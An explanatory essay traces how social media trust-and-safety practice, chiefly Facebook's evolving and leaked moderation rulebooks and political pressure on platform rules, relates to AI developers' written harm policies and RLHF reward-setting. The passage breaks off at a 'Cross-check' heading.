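# How Social Media Trust-and-Safety Policy Shaped the Harm Policies of AI Developers

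## What trust-and-safety teams do, and how a written policy becomes a training reward

Trust and safety is the part of an internet company that writes and enforces rules on harmful or unwanted content and conduct. Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) have done this work for about two decades. AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, now write similar rules about what their models may say. They also use some of these rules in training, where people or other models score a model's answers against the rules, and the scores change how the model answers afterward.

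### The jobs inside trust and safety

Trust-and-safety work is older than its name. David Sullivan, who directs an industry group called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, traced it back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s in a podcast conversation, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (2025). Although outsiders mostly picture moderators, who decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, most professionals in the field do other work, as Shulruff and Menking point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), which draws on interviews with 47 of them.

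The field's membership body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the other jobs in *Key Functions and Roles*. Content policy staff decide what a platform allows and write the rules. Operations staff run daily enforcement and usually manage the moderators, either directly or through an outside vendor. Engineers build the review tools and the machine-learning models that enforce rules automatically. Lawyers handle legal risk, and a public policy team deals with governments and advocacy groups. Small companies merge these jobs, but in large ones the person who writes a rule rarely applies it, so the text has to explain nearly everything the writer meant.

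Platforms also handle appeals, which are users' requests to reconsider a decision, most often one against their own post. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, platforms usually process appeals with the same tools and structures as the original review, which keeps the two consistent but can also repeat the original mistake. Appeals are useful to the company too, because deliberate rule-breakers seldom file them, so they mostly concern decisions that users sincerely think were wrong. A few cases go to reviewers outside the company, the best known of which is the Oversight Board, a panel that rules on a small number of Meta's decisions.

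### The documents on each side

A platform typically has two layers of policy. Its community standards are the public rules for users, written in accessible and fairly loose language. Its enforcement guidelines are the longer, often confidential instructions that tell moderators how to apply those standards. TSPA's *Policy Development* uses nudity to show why the enforcement guidelines grow. If a platform bans images of nude female nipples to keep out sexual content, the ban also catches photographs of breastfeeding, so the policy team adds an exception. The exception then lets through fetish images of adults breastfeeding, so the team narrows it to a human child. The team then has to tell moderators how to judge a child's age and whether the child must be latched to the breast at that moment.

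Legal writers distinguish between a rule, which names exact conditions (no posts saying X), and a standard, which leaves judgment to whoever applies it (no abusive posts). "No nudity" is worded like a rule but works as a standard until someone decides how to treat body paint, statues and news photographs. But adding detail makes guidelines longer and harder to learn and maintain, and it leaves moderators less room to deal sensibly with a post that nobody foresaw.

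AI developers have more layers of policy, partly because they govern both their customers and their models. A usage policy is the developer's public set of rules on what customers may do with its models. For the models themselves, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes a content policy from a behavior policy. The content policy is a written taxonomy of which requests or outputs count as unsafe, and the behavior policy sets out how a model should answer each kind of request in that taxonomy. The paper's example content policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The matching behavior policy has three kinds of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state, and compliance. Compliance is included because models also fail by over-refusal, which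 means refusing a request that the developer's policy would allow, such as a request to classify a hateful passage rather than write one.

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described the first draft as reflecting documentation that OpenAI was already using internally, along with research and work in progress.

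| | Platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules for users or customers | Community standards | Usage policy |
| Public description of intended model behavior | None | For example, OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Detailed definitions of harmful material | Enforcement guidelines | Content policy |
| What to do in each kind of case | Enforcement guidelines | Behavior policy |
| Working instructions | Enforcement guidelines, lists of groups and slurs | Instructions for annotators, criteria for graders |
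| Who applies them | Moderators and automated systems | Annotators and graders |

The match is rough. A platform has nothing like the Model Spec because it does not write its users' posts.

### How a written policy enters training

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number, the reward. For a board game a programmer can write down the reward directly, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief or explosives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this, in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by replacing "hand-written reward functions with learned preference models". The usual sequence is this:

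1. The developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good conversations.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and annotators compare them. An annotator is a person who labels or ranks model outputs to produce training data.
3. The developer trains a second model on those comparisons. This reward model predicts how good an answer is.
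4. The language model answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

The third step commonly rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

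Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response with a 2-point lead has a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices annotators made. The formula doesn't include the written policy, so the reward model learns about the policy only from those choices.

Annotators' instructions are one place where a policy enters training. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, describes how human reviewers rated outputs under the company's guidelines. Some instructions were as specific as "do not complete requests for illegal content", and others were as broad as avoiding positions on controversial topics. OpenAI staff met the reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the guidance. Instructions can also specify numerical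 scores, as in a simplified example from the paper by Mu and colleagues. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7 points, each flaw, such as a judgmental tone, lowers the score by one point, and any disallowed content sets the score at 1.

When the instructions don't cover a case, annotators use their own judgment. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators who ranked answers to people asking about self-harm favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. A reward model trained on those rankings would tend to give higher scores to answers with the US number, wherever the user lived.

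The other place is the set of criteria that a developer gives to a grader, a language model that judges answers against written criteria. The developer can use the grader's verdict as a training reward or only as a test score. Mu and colleagues argue that instructions precise enough for annotators also suit a language model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards add a grader's judgments on such criteria to the reward model's score. The grader's prompt contains the policy text, or a version of it, so no annotator has to interpret the policy case by case. People still write the criteria and check the grader against examples they have labeled.

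Here, "reward-setting policy" means any written policy used to determine the reward a model receives in training. Annotator instructions and grader criteria are both examples. A usage policy counts only if the developer also uses it to score answers.

### Removing a post and training a model

A moderator applies a rule to one post, after its author has written it. A mistake mainly affects that post and its author, and the platform can restore the post. Removal is the standard measure, and the author can usually see it and has a reason to complain. Discord, a chat service, includes an appeal link in its violation notices, and users with appeal rights under the European Union's Digital Services Act have six months to use it. Authors may never notice less visible measures, such as showing a post to fewer people.

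A reward-setting policy is applied to answers that the model produces during training, before any user is involved. Each score makes the model slightly more or less likely to give a certain kind of answer, and the combined effect carries over to every later conversation, including ones on subjects that no annotator or grader looked at. A user may well see the result, such as a refusal, but not the policy being applied, because that happened months earlier and to somebody else's prompt. The user therefore has no individual decision to appeal. Correcting a mistake requires new labels or new criteria, and then more training.

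Users also cannot easily work out where a bad answer came from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from its published text. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new cases in unintended ways. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A published behavior document helps a good deal because readers can compare an odd answer with the stated intention, but they cannot tell from it whether the annotators, the grader or the training itself went wrong.

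AI developers also do some ordinary moderation. OpenAI monitors how people use its products and enforces its usage policies, and this work is much more like a platform's moderation than training a model is.

### Opacity, inconsistency and political pressure

Platform rules have attracted three lasting complaints, and each can arise for a reward-setting policy in some form.

Opacity means that the people affected by a rule cannot find out what it is or how the company applies it. When Klonick studied Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for *The New Governors* (2017), how and why platforms moderated speech was still "largely opaque". Companies had reasons for secrecy. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (2023), mention threats to staff, users' privacy and a reluctance to show bad actors how to get around the rules. TSPA adds the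 work of keeping a public text current, and worries about lawsuits and about how the public would react to detailed writing on ugly subjects. Most of these reasons also apply to AI developers. OpenAI states that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Training adds a kind of opacity that platforms had to a lesser degree, because publishing every instruction would still not reveal what the reward model had learned from them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), complained that very little information about reward models was available.

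Inconsistency means that like cases get different results under the same rule. Ravi Iyer, a researcher who formerly worked at Meta, contrasts it with bias in the conversation published by Frazier and colleagues. Bias concerns where a company draws the line, which people will never agree on. Inconsistency concerns whether decisions follow that line, and Iyer expects AI to solve this problem. That seems too optimistic, because a grader that misreads a criterion may make the same mistake every time. Policy changes also cause trouble. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat, in *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*, that by the time staff have finished discussing the nuances of a policy, "the policy may have already evolved". OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* acknowledges that labels collected under the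 old version can then be out of date. A developer that keeps using them trains its model on two policies at once.

Political pressure means attempts by governments, politicians or organized political groups to change what a company allows. Some of it takes the form of law. When a government presses a private company to change what speech it allows, without a legal order, this is called jawboning. Much of the other outside influence on platforms is commercial, such as an advertiser's threat to leave. Even people inside a company can find it hard to tell what counts as political pressure. TSPA notes that some platforms tie their bans to a government's list of terrorist organizations, so officials can change a group's standing on the platform by editing the list, without anyone at the company changing the policy. AI developers faced political complaints early. In February 2023, after users had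 shared ChatGPT answers that they considered politically biased, OpenAI published part of its reviewer guidelines, including an instruction not to favor any political group.

### What "precursor" can mean

People who call platform policy a precursor of AI policy may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need different evidence.

One possibility is that the same people did both jobs, which career records can confirm or rule out. Sullivan said in 2025 that many of the trust-and-safety staff laid off by Twitter and other companies had moved to smaller platforms, universities and vendors, and that some had gone to work on AI.

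Another possibility is that AI developers borrowed documents or methods: a list of harm categories, a way of writing guidelines, a labeling procedure. Showing this would require matching text, a citation or a participant's account. Such borrowing would not be unusual. TSPA reports that new platforms frequently start from boilerplate terms or mirror an established company's basic policies, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put that document in the public domain for others to adapt. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. "Content policy" names a department at a platform and a taxonomy in OpenAI's paper, but two groups could easily choose such a plain phrase independently.

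The remaining possibility is that both industries ran into similar problems independently. When any company gives many people the same written text, they fill its gaps in different ways. TSPA describes this among moderators, and OpenAI's researchers, who saw it among annotators in the case of the hotline numbers, could have found it without knowing anything about Facebook. Such a resemblance can still be useful, because a remedy that failed on a platform may fail again for the same reason, but it isn't evidence of influence.

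Sullivan's impression was that three groups at AI companies were not talking to each other enough: the trust-and-safety teams, the teams working on catastrophic risks, and the "responsible AI" teams, which deal with bias and accountability. A former platform policy writer could therefore join an AI developer and have no role in writing the instructions that set the reward, so even a well-documented career move doesn't prove that the person influenced training.

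## Facebook's moderation rulebook, from one page to publication

Around 2008, Facebook's instructions to its moderators fit on one page. Dave Willner, who soon took charge of content policy and much later worked at OpenAI, told Klonick it was a list of things to delete, "things like Hitler and naked people", with no stated reasoning. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts there before he did and later married him, remembered most of her training as a single instruction to take down whatever made her feel bad. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the page ended with similar advice, to remove anything else that made the moderator uncomfortable.

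The date of the one-page checklist is uncertain. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024) says that in 2010 Facebook had 100 million users and Willner and about a dozen colleagues were working from the checklist. But The New Republic's *The Delete Squad* gives the same user count for when Willner was hired, around 2008. Klonick dates the first long draft of the rules to 2009, so 2008 looks more likely for the single page.

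Nudity was on the list partly because of MySpace, then the other leading social network. MySpace had many photographs of scantily clad people, and law-enforcement agents across the United States were investigating whether sexual predators used it. Chris Kelly, Facebook's first general counsel, told Angwin and Grassegger that he wanted to keep Facebook out of the same trouble.

### From examples to a framework

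A list of examples doesn't help much with a post unlike any of them. A picture of Hitler may be racism or political commentary, and a photo of a gun may be a threat or the cover of a rap album. Willner, who reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, soon found the one-page rulebook too loose and looked for a better model.

Willner, who had just graduated, started with university anti-harassment codes, but their ban on speech that creates a "hostile environment" was too vague to apply. He then considered American law, which depends on whether a speaker intends to incite imminent violence and is likely to succeed, and European group libel laws, which depend on whether the speech lowers a group's standing in society. According to The New Republic, he rejected both because a 22-year-old reviewer in Dublin or Hyderabad could not judge intentions or social consequences in 20 seconds. He wanted moderators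 to decide using only the information in a user's complaint, applying the policy "like an algorithm".

The team still needed a reason for each rule. Jud Hoffman, who joined as global policy manager around 2010, told Angwin and Grassegger that Facebook's mission of openness favored leaving posts up. To set limits, the team turned to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The team later decided that physical harm alone was too narrow a standard.

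Willner then had to turn each reason into something a moderator could see in a post. His example was that you can't tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them, but you can tell them to "delete photos with orange hats in them". His first full draft ran to roughly 15,000 words.

To judge threats, for example, Hoffman's team looked for four details (time, place, method and target) and treated a threat as credible if it contained three of them. A leaked manual from 2012 gives the example of someone who announces a plan to stab Lisa H. at the frat party. Moderators must escalate this threat because it includes a method, a target and a place. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve doesn't count as credible, because nobody could carry it out.

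Art was harder to define because, as Willner put it, "There are no art pixels". The team realized that most art raised no question, and that moderators needed help only where a work might break another rule, such as the one on nudity. By 2017 the guidelines allowed handmade art that showed sexual activity but banned digital art that did. Bickert (2017), Facebook's head of global policy management, explained in *Facebook's Community Standards* that digitally generated nudes were more likely to be pornographic. The guidelines therefore used "handmade" as a proxy for "art". Moderators can usually tell whether a work is handmade, but the proxy misclassifies the work of serious artists who use a computer.

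### Why growth pushed Facebook toward rules

Klonick describes this history as a move from standards to rules with three causes: rapid growth in users and posts, a more international user base, and a growing reliance on moderators with diverse backgrounds. Early moderators were mostly recent graduates in California, much like the users, and could interpret vague instructions in roughly the same way. That stopped being true once Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another, with an outsourcing partner, in Hyderabad in 2010. Separate rules for each region would not have helped. Willner asked whose rules would apply if a Greek user insulted Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reported it.

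In Hyderabad, trainers gave a group of new moderators a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Hoffman recalled that wrong decisions spiked within a day or two because the moderators were deleting pictures of open-mouth kissing. This is one manager's memory rather than a measurement, but it fits Klonick's explanation well, since the only instruction that failed was the one that relied on a shared sense of what was indecent.

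YouTube's rules developed similarly without Willner. Its reviewers had a one-page list in mid-2006 and a six-page booklet a few months later, and by 2011 a growing set of rules and exceptions had largely replaced the earlier standards. Willner's taste for precision is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the change at Facebook.

The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Impossible Job*, says Facebook's rules became really complex in 2013, when a campaign group persuaded advertisers to stop working with the company over rape jokes. Facebook needed exact rules because it was growing, and public complaints help explain why it kept adding to them.

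Facebook's rule writers knew that exact rules had drawbacks. Bullying, for instance, usually depends on a history between two people that a moderator can't see. Hoffman's team instead had Facebook remove a post if a private individual reported it as being about them and said they disliked it. Hoffman was sure that people gamed this rule and never knew whether it was right. Willner accepted such drawbacks as unavoidable at many millions of decisions a day, and called the approach "fundamentally not rights-oriented".

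### "I hate Islam" and "I hate Muslims"

Hate speech was harder to handle this way than threats were. Facebook couldn't just ban a racial slur, Hoffman said, because members of the group it targets also use it among themselves. The team's most important rule on hate speech banned attacks on groups of people but allowed attacks on institutions. A user could write "I hate Islam" or "I hate the Pope", but not "I hate Muslims" or "I hate Catholics".

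A moderator applying this rule only has to identify what the post attacks. Attacks on a faith, a leader or a country stay up, but attacks on the people who belong to a faith or country come down. The moderator doesn't have to guess how a Muslim reader would feel or whether anyone might riot. The distinction also gave Facebook a consistent reply to governments that wanted it to delete blasphemy.

That reply was put to a hard test in September 2012, when many people initially blamed *Innocence of Muslims*, a video attacking Muhammad, for deadly violence in Libya. Willner and his colleagues watched it, found no explicit statement denigrating Muslims as people, and left it up. The New Republic praised the outcome on free-speech grounds. The rule is weak because a writer who despises Muslims can usually say so by talking about Islam, and the post then counts as criticism of a religion. Facebook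 kept the distinction anyway. In *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, a company reply to later complaints from ProPublica, Osofsky still listed criticism of religions, professions and political ideologies as permitted.

### Why the rules covered "white men" but not "black children"

On June 28, 2017, Angwin and Grassegger published an account of the documents Facebook used to train moderators on hate speech. On one slide, Facebook asked which of three groups (female drivers, black children and white men) the policy protected. The correct answer was white men. ProPublica recreated the slides for publication, and Facebook said the exact wording might have changed slightly since.

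The answer followed from two lists, which Techdirt reproduced. The protected traits were sex, race, religious affiliation, ethnicity, national origin, sexual orientation, gender identity, and serious disability or disease. The unprotected ones were social class, occupation, continental origin, political ideology, appearance, religions, age and countries. Religions and countries are unprotected while religious affiliation and national origin are protected, which is the distinction between institutions and groups again. A moderator could apply the lists in three steps:

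1. Check whether the post contains an attack, such as a slur, a call for violence, a call to exclude people or a degrading generalization.
2. Split the description of the target into its separate traits.
3. Look up each trait. If all of them are protected, delete the post. If any of them is unprotected, the target is only a "subset" of a protected group, and users have much more latitude.

The full protection applies only when every trait that defines the target is protected.

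| Target | Traits | Every trait protected? | Full protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Black children | Race, age | No | No |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | No | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religious affiliation, being radicalized | No | No |

Two posts from that spring show the effect. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and the post stayed up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days. Both decisions followed the written rule and neither relied on a special exception for politicians, though to an outsider they looked like bias or carelessness.

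The rule's designers listed traits without regard to who usually suffers discrimination because Facebook wanted one standard for the whole world. Citron objected that this color-blindness would "protect the people who least need it" and withhold protection from those who do need it. Bickert replied that no policy for a global community leads to perfect outcomes. That reply has some merit, because a rule based on disadvantage would require someone to decide which groups are disadvantaged in each country, and moderators would disagree. But color-blindness explains only why Facebook removed attacks on white men, not why it left up attacks on black children.

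Black children went unprotected because of how the rules treated subsets. A person familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that some subgroups, such as female drivers, hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. Facebook could have protected any group with at least one protected trait, and moderators could have applied that rule just as quickly and consistently. It would have covered black children, but also female drivers and radicalized Muslims, so Facebook would have deleted more posts. The company had chosen to err toward leaving posts up, and that choice looked terrible in the case of black children. Better enforcement would have made no difference, since a perfectly accurate moderator or a language model grading posts against the same text would have given the same answer.

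Facebook added categories to deal with some other awkward results. After large numbers of Syrians arrived in Europe, it made migrants "quasi-protected". Users could not call for violence against them or dehumanize them, but could call for their exclusion, presumably so that people could argue about immigration. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the ban on dehumanizing comparisons applied to nouns. Another exception let users say that Nazis belonged in a concentration camp, because the policy classed Nazis as a hate group.

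### The leaks

The public learned most of this from documents that Facebook hadn't meant to release. The first came from Amine Derkaoui, a 21-year-old Moroccan who had trained to screen Facebook posts through an outsourcing firm. Beyerstein's *Sidney's Picks* quotes his complaint to Gawker that the firm paid $1 an hour and was exploiting the third world. In February 2012 Gawker published the manual he had used, "Abuse Standards 6.1: Operation Manual for Live Content Moderators". Facebook already had public community standards, but Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) said they stayed "miles back" from spelling out the rules.

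Readers mostly laughed at the manual. The digital-rights group EFF noted with some dismay that it banned female nipples but allowed crushed heads "so long as no insides are showing". EFF expected underpaid and inexperienced moderators to apply such rules unevenly, and argued for a robust system of appeals. According to Klonick, the text was the contractor's approximation of Facebook's rules rather than the rules themselves. Facebook fired the outside firm, and Willner worked harder to remove subjective judgments from the rules. This first leak made the rules more precise, but Facebook made no move to publish them.

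Facebook expanded its public standards in March 2015 (Worland, 2015, *Facebook updated its community standards*), but the moderators' instructions stayed private. In 2016 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* obtained excerpts from them. According to Digital Trends, the excerpts already included the ban on verbal attacks against a "protected category".

The largest leak before Facebook published its rulebook was the Guardian's Facebook Files of May 2017, a set of more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. The Irish Times' *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, gives examples of the rules. Moderators were to delete "Someone shoot Trump" but could leave up advice on how to snap a woman's neck. The test for credible threats mostly explains the difference. Heads of state had special protection, while the advice described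 a method but no particular victim, time or place. Videos of violent deaths could also stay up, with a warning, because Facebook thought they might raise awareness of war crimes or mental illness. Moderators told the Guardian that they often had about 10 seconds to decide.

Bickert defended the policies within days but did not promise to publish them. When ProPublica published its story in June, Facebook still didn't usually tell users which rule they had broken, and it accepted appeals only from people who had lost a whole profile, page or group. Bickert said the company was exploring appeals for single posts.

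### The case for secrecy

In 2017, Bickert said Facebook held back details because it didn't want "to encourage people to find workarounds". Exact rules make workarounds easier to find. Anyone who knew how Facebook treated subsets could attack a race or religion and escape deletion by adding one unprotected word. But people had still evaded the rules while they were secret, as Hoffman's experience with bullying shows, and users could learn a good deal about the rules by watching which posts stayed up. Eleven months after Bickert's statement, Facebook published a detailed version of the rules without changing them. It didn't estimate in any of its announcements how much evasion secrecy had prevented.

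A less noble reason is that detailed rules look awful in print. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms, was fairly sympathetic about this in *Facebook can't moderate in secret any more*, an essay that Data & Society cross-posted in response to the Facebook Files. He argued that public standards can sound principled because they are abstract, but detailed instructions for moderators were bound to look bad once published in full. Somebody has to say how much gore is too much, and any answer will sound callous. Gillespie still disagreed with several of the decisions, including the one about neck-snapping, and thought the most telling fact was that the documents had to be leaked. A small team in one company had decided what was obscene or hateful for everybody else, without any public debate.

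I think a practical problem mattered more. While Facebook kept its moderation rulebook secret, users could not tell whether moderators had applied a bad rule or made a bad decision.

Stacey Patton, a journalism professor at a historically black university, asked on Facebook why people treat white vigilantes' killings of unarmed black people differently from killings among black people. Moderators removed the post and disabled her account for three days without telling her why. The post doesn't seem to have broken any rule, so the moderators probably misapplied the policy, whereas Delgado's removal followed the policy as written. Fixing the problem in Patton's case would mean retraining a moderator, and in Delgado's it would mean rewriting the rule, but neither woman could tell which to ask for.

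Secrecy also kept the rules from the people most likely to notice a bad one. Many outside readers objected to the slide about black children as soon as they saw it.

### What publication changed

On April 24, 2018, Facebook put its enforcement guidelines online. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, gave two reasons: people would understand where the company drew the line, and experts could help to improve the rules. In giving the second reason, Bickert accepted much of the case against secrecy. Bickert didn't mention the leaks, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) began with the Guardian's documents and the debate they had started. Because Facebook published the guidelines after the leaks and that debate, they probably had some influence on the decision.

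The rules stayed the same, but users could now read 27 pages of them. They had previously seen only a condensed, more broadly worded version, Fortune (2018) reported. *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* reported that the text ran to nearly 8,000 words, covered more than 20 offenses, and was specific enough to ban videos of people swinging infants by their limbs. Gillespie's prediction about appearances proved correct. Jeong, in *Turns out Facebook moderation sucks because its guidelines suck*, found the official text fascinating and convoluted.

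In the same announcement, Facebook said users could now appeal the removal of individual posts for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person would review each appeal, typically within 24 hours. Because the guidelines were now public, users could cite their wording when making their case. Later that year, Facebook began publishing minutes of the meetings where staff discussed changes to the rules.

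It is unclear how much stayed internal. Bickert wrote that the public standards now "closely mirror our internal guidelines". But the published text was about half as long as Willner's first draft of 2009, and Klonick had described an internal document of more than eighty pages. These counts may not cover the same material. Still, in December 2018 the New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of rulebooks, which an employee had handed over out of concern that the company had too much power and made too many mistakes. The report, reprinted in New Straits Times (2019), describes a maze of PowerPoint slides sent to moderators around the world. According to the New York Times' *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents*, Facebook kept these rulebooks, and even their existence, largely secret.

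Facebook (2018) answered that its policies were public, "not 'secret' or 'closely held'", and that it published changes every month. The two sides were partly talking about different documents, since Facebook had published its policies and the newspaper had obtained the slides that moderators used to learn and apply them. An AI developer that publishes its usage policy but keeps its annotator instructions private leaves a similar gap.

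The New York Times reported that a paperwork error had allowed Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, to remain on Facebook. The company replied that it had designated the group a hate organization in April 2018 and immediately begun removing support for it, but acknowledged that one outdated training deck had been in circulation. Readers of the public standards could not have found the error, because it was in the training material.

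## Political pressure on platform rules

YouTube's reviewers had been using written rules for only a few months when the Thai government blocked the site in late 2006. Officials sent Google, which had just bought YouTube, a list of 20 videos and said they would lift the block only after Google removed them. Nicole Wong, Google's deputy general counsel, ran YouTube's content policy and had to decide whether to comply.

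### Thailand, Turkey and a US senator

Some of the 20 videos were sexually explicit or hateful and broke YouTube's own rules. Others mocked the king, such as with a doctored picture of feet on his head, which was legal in the United States but could bring up to 15 years in prison in Thailand. Others criticized the law against insulting the king, which offended the government but didn't seem to be illegal. According to *Google's Gatekeepers* (2008), Jeffrey Rosen's New York Times Magazine article as reposted by Coolloud, Wong blocked the clearly illegal videos for users in Thailand but refused to remove those that merely offended officials. She had first thought the doctored pictures were just stupid, but she took the matter more seriously after a trip to Thailand, where some people wept as they described how much the insults offended them.

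In March 2007 a Turkish judge ordered telecom companies to block YouTube because Greek football fans had posted a parody news broadcast announcing that Atatürk was gay. Google replied that users had already taken the video down, but prosecutors then objected to dozens more. One Google lawyer wanted to protect as much speech as possible, while another worried about the dozen or so employees in the Turkish office. Wong again blocked only the videos that clearly broke local law, and only in Turkey, and the judges restored access. In June 2008 a prosecutor demanded that Google block the videos worldwide to protect the sensitivities of Turks abroad. Google refused, and Turkey went on blocking YouTube.

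Both governments used access to their market as leverage, but neither got YouTube to change its written rules. Blocking by country limited each concession to one country's users, but it worked only as long as the government accepted a local block.

Facebook at that time removed material worldwide when it complied with a foreign demand, and it wrote some political sensitivities into its enforcement guidelines. Under the manual that leaked in 2012, moderators had to escalate maps of Kurdistan, pictures of burning Turkish flags and all attacks on Atatürk. The instructions on maps and flags are hard to explain without reference to Turkey. Facebook also removed posts supporting the Kurdistan Workers' Party, but Turkey may have had nothing to do with that ban, because the United States lists the group as a terrorist organization.

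American politicians couldn't block YouTube, but they could press it to remove videos. In May 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff demanded that Google remove dozens of videos that he described as jihadist. Wong's team watched each one and removed some. Lieberman then demanded the removal of everything produced by Islamist terrorist organizations, including videos without violence or hate speech. Google defended its users' right to express unpopular views, but in September YouTube added a rule against videos "intended to incite violence". The rule was much narrower than Lieberman's demand, and the timing doesn't prove that he caused it. Still, YouTube changed its written rules within four months of his complaint, which it hadn't done with Thailand or Turkey.

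### A White House request in 2012

In September 2012, YouTube and Facebook both found that *Innocence of Muslims* broke none of their rules, though YouTube temporarily blocked the video in Libya and Egypt as violence spread. The White House then asked YouTube to reconsider, partly hoping to calm the violence. Both companies stuck to their decisions.

The White House's request had no law or threat of a block behind it, and both companies could point to a written rule that already covered the case. A vague rule would probably have made a refusal harder to explain. But written rules helped much less when the case involved an American presidential candidate.

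### Trump's post on banning Muslims

In December 2015 Donald Trump posted a video on Facebook calling for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. According to documents ProPublica reviewed, his posts on the proposal broke Facebook's written policy against "calls for exclusion" of a protected group. Trump targeted Muslims in general rather than a subset, so a moderator following the steps Facebook taught in 2017 would have deleted the video.

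Zuckerberg wanted to remove it, according to former employees quoted in NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020), a syndicated Washington Post report. There is no sign that anyone outside the company asked Facebook to keep the video. Employees pressed for removal at a company-wide meeting, and Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy and Facebook's most prominent Republican, argued against it. Bickert drafted a document with four options:

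- remove the post as hate speech
- make a one-time exception for it
- exempt political discourse in general
- weaken the rules for everyone, so that any user could write "No blacks allowed"

A Facebook spokesman said the company never seriously considered weakening the rules for everyone. The executives chose to make an allowance for newsworthy political discourse but didn't write it into the policies. For several years the company applied it case by case, and Zuckerberg made the most controversial decisions. When Kaplan announced a formal newsworthiness policy in October 2016, the company didn't mention Trump's part in it.

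Facebook gives a different account. Its spokesman traced the 2016 policy to the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Moderators had removed it from the Facebook pages of a Norwegian author, a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister. Hours after the editor protested on his front page, Facebook admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules. Moderators had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before, from users who could not publicize their complaints as he did. Bickert said executives had taken Trump's video as a position on immigration policy rather than a statement about all Muslims.

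The photograph could well have prompted the formal policy, since the unwritten allowance had already existed for ten months. Bickert's explanation is less convincing. Voters do need to hear what a candidate proposes, but if the video only stated a policy position, it broke no rule and Facebook didn't need an allowance for it.

In September 2019 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, announced a much broader exemption. Fact-checkers would not evaluate politicians' claims, and most of the community standards would not apply to politicians unless their words risked violence or other real-world harm. More than 250 employees signed a petition against it.

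By then Trump was president and regularly accused Facebook of opposing him. In May 2020, during protests in Minnesota, he posted "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Facebook's Washington staff urged the White House to change the wording or delete the post, an opportunity ordinary users don't get before Facebook makes a decision. Trump later wrote that he had meant the post as a warning. That explanation fitted a Facebook rule that let leaders warn the public about the use of force, and Zuckerberg cited the explanation when he kept the post up.

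The same month, staff wanted to remove Trump's false claim that Michigan's secretary of state had illegally sent absentee ballots to voters. Facebook had a rule against misleading claims about how to vote. According to *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*, another Washington Post article reprinted by The Irish News, Kaplan argued that users should be free to call election rules illegal because someone might eventually challenge those rules in court. Facebook left the post up and kept its rule.

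These decisions didn't always favor Trump, and Facebook evidently made some of them based on how the result would look. In June 2020 an initial internal assessment found that Trump campaign ads with Nazi symbolism broke no rule. Facebook removed them anyway, after executives argued that leaving them up would look like pandering to the president. Later that month, as Verizon, Unilever and other advertisers pulled their ads, Zuckerberg agreed to label newsworthy posts that broke the rules.

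### Cross-check

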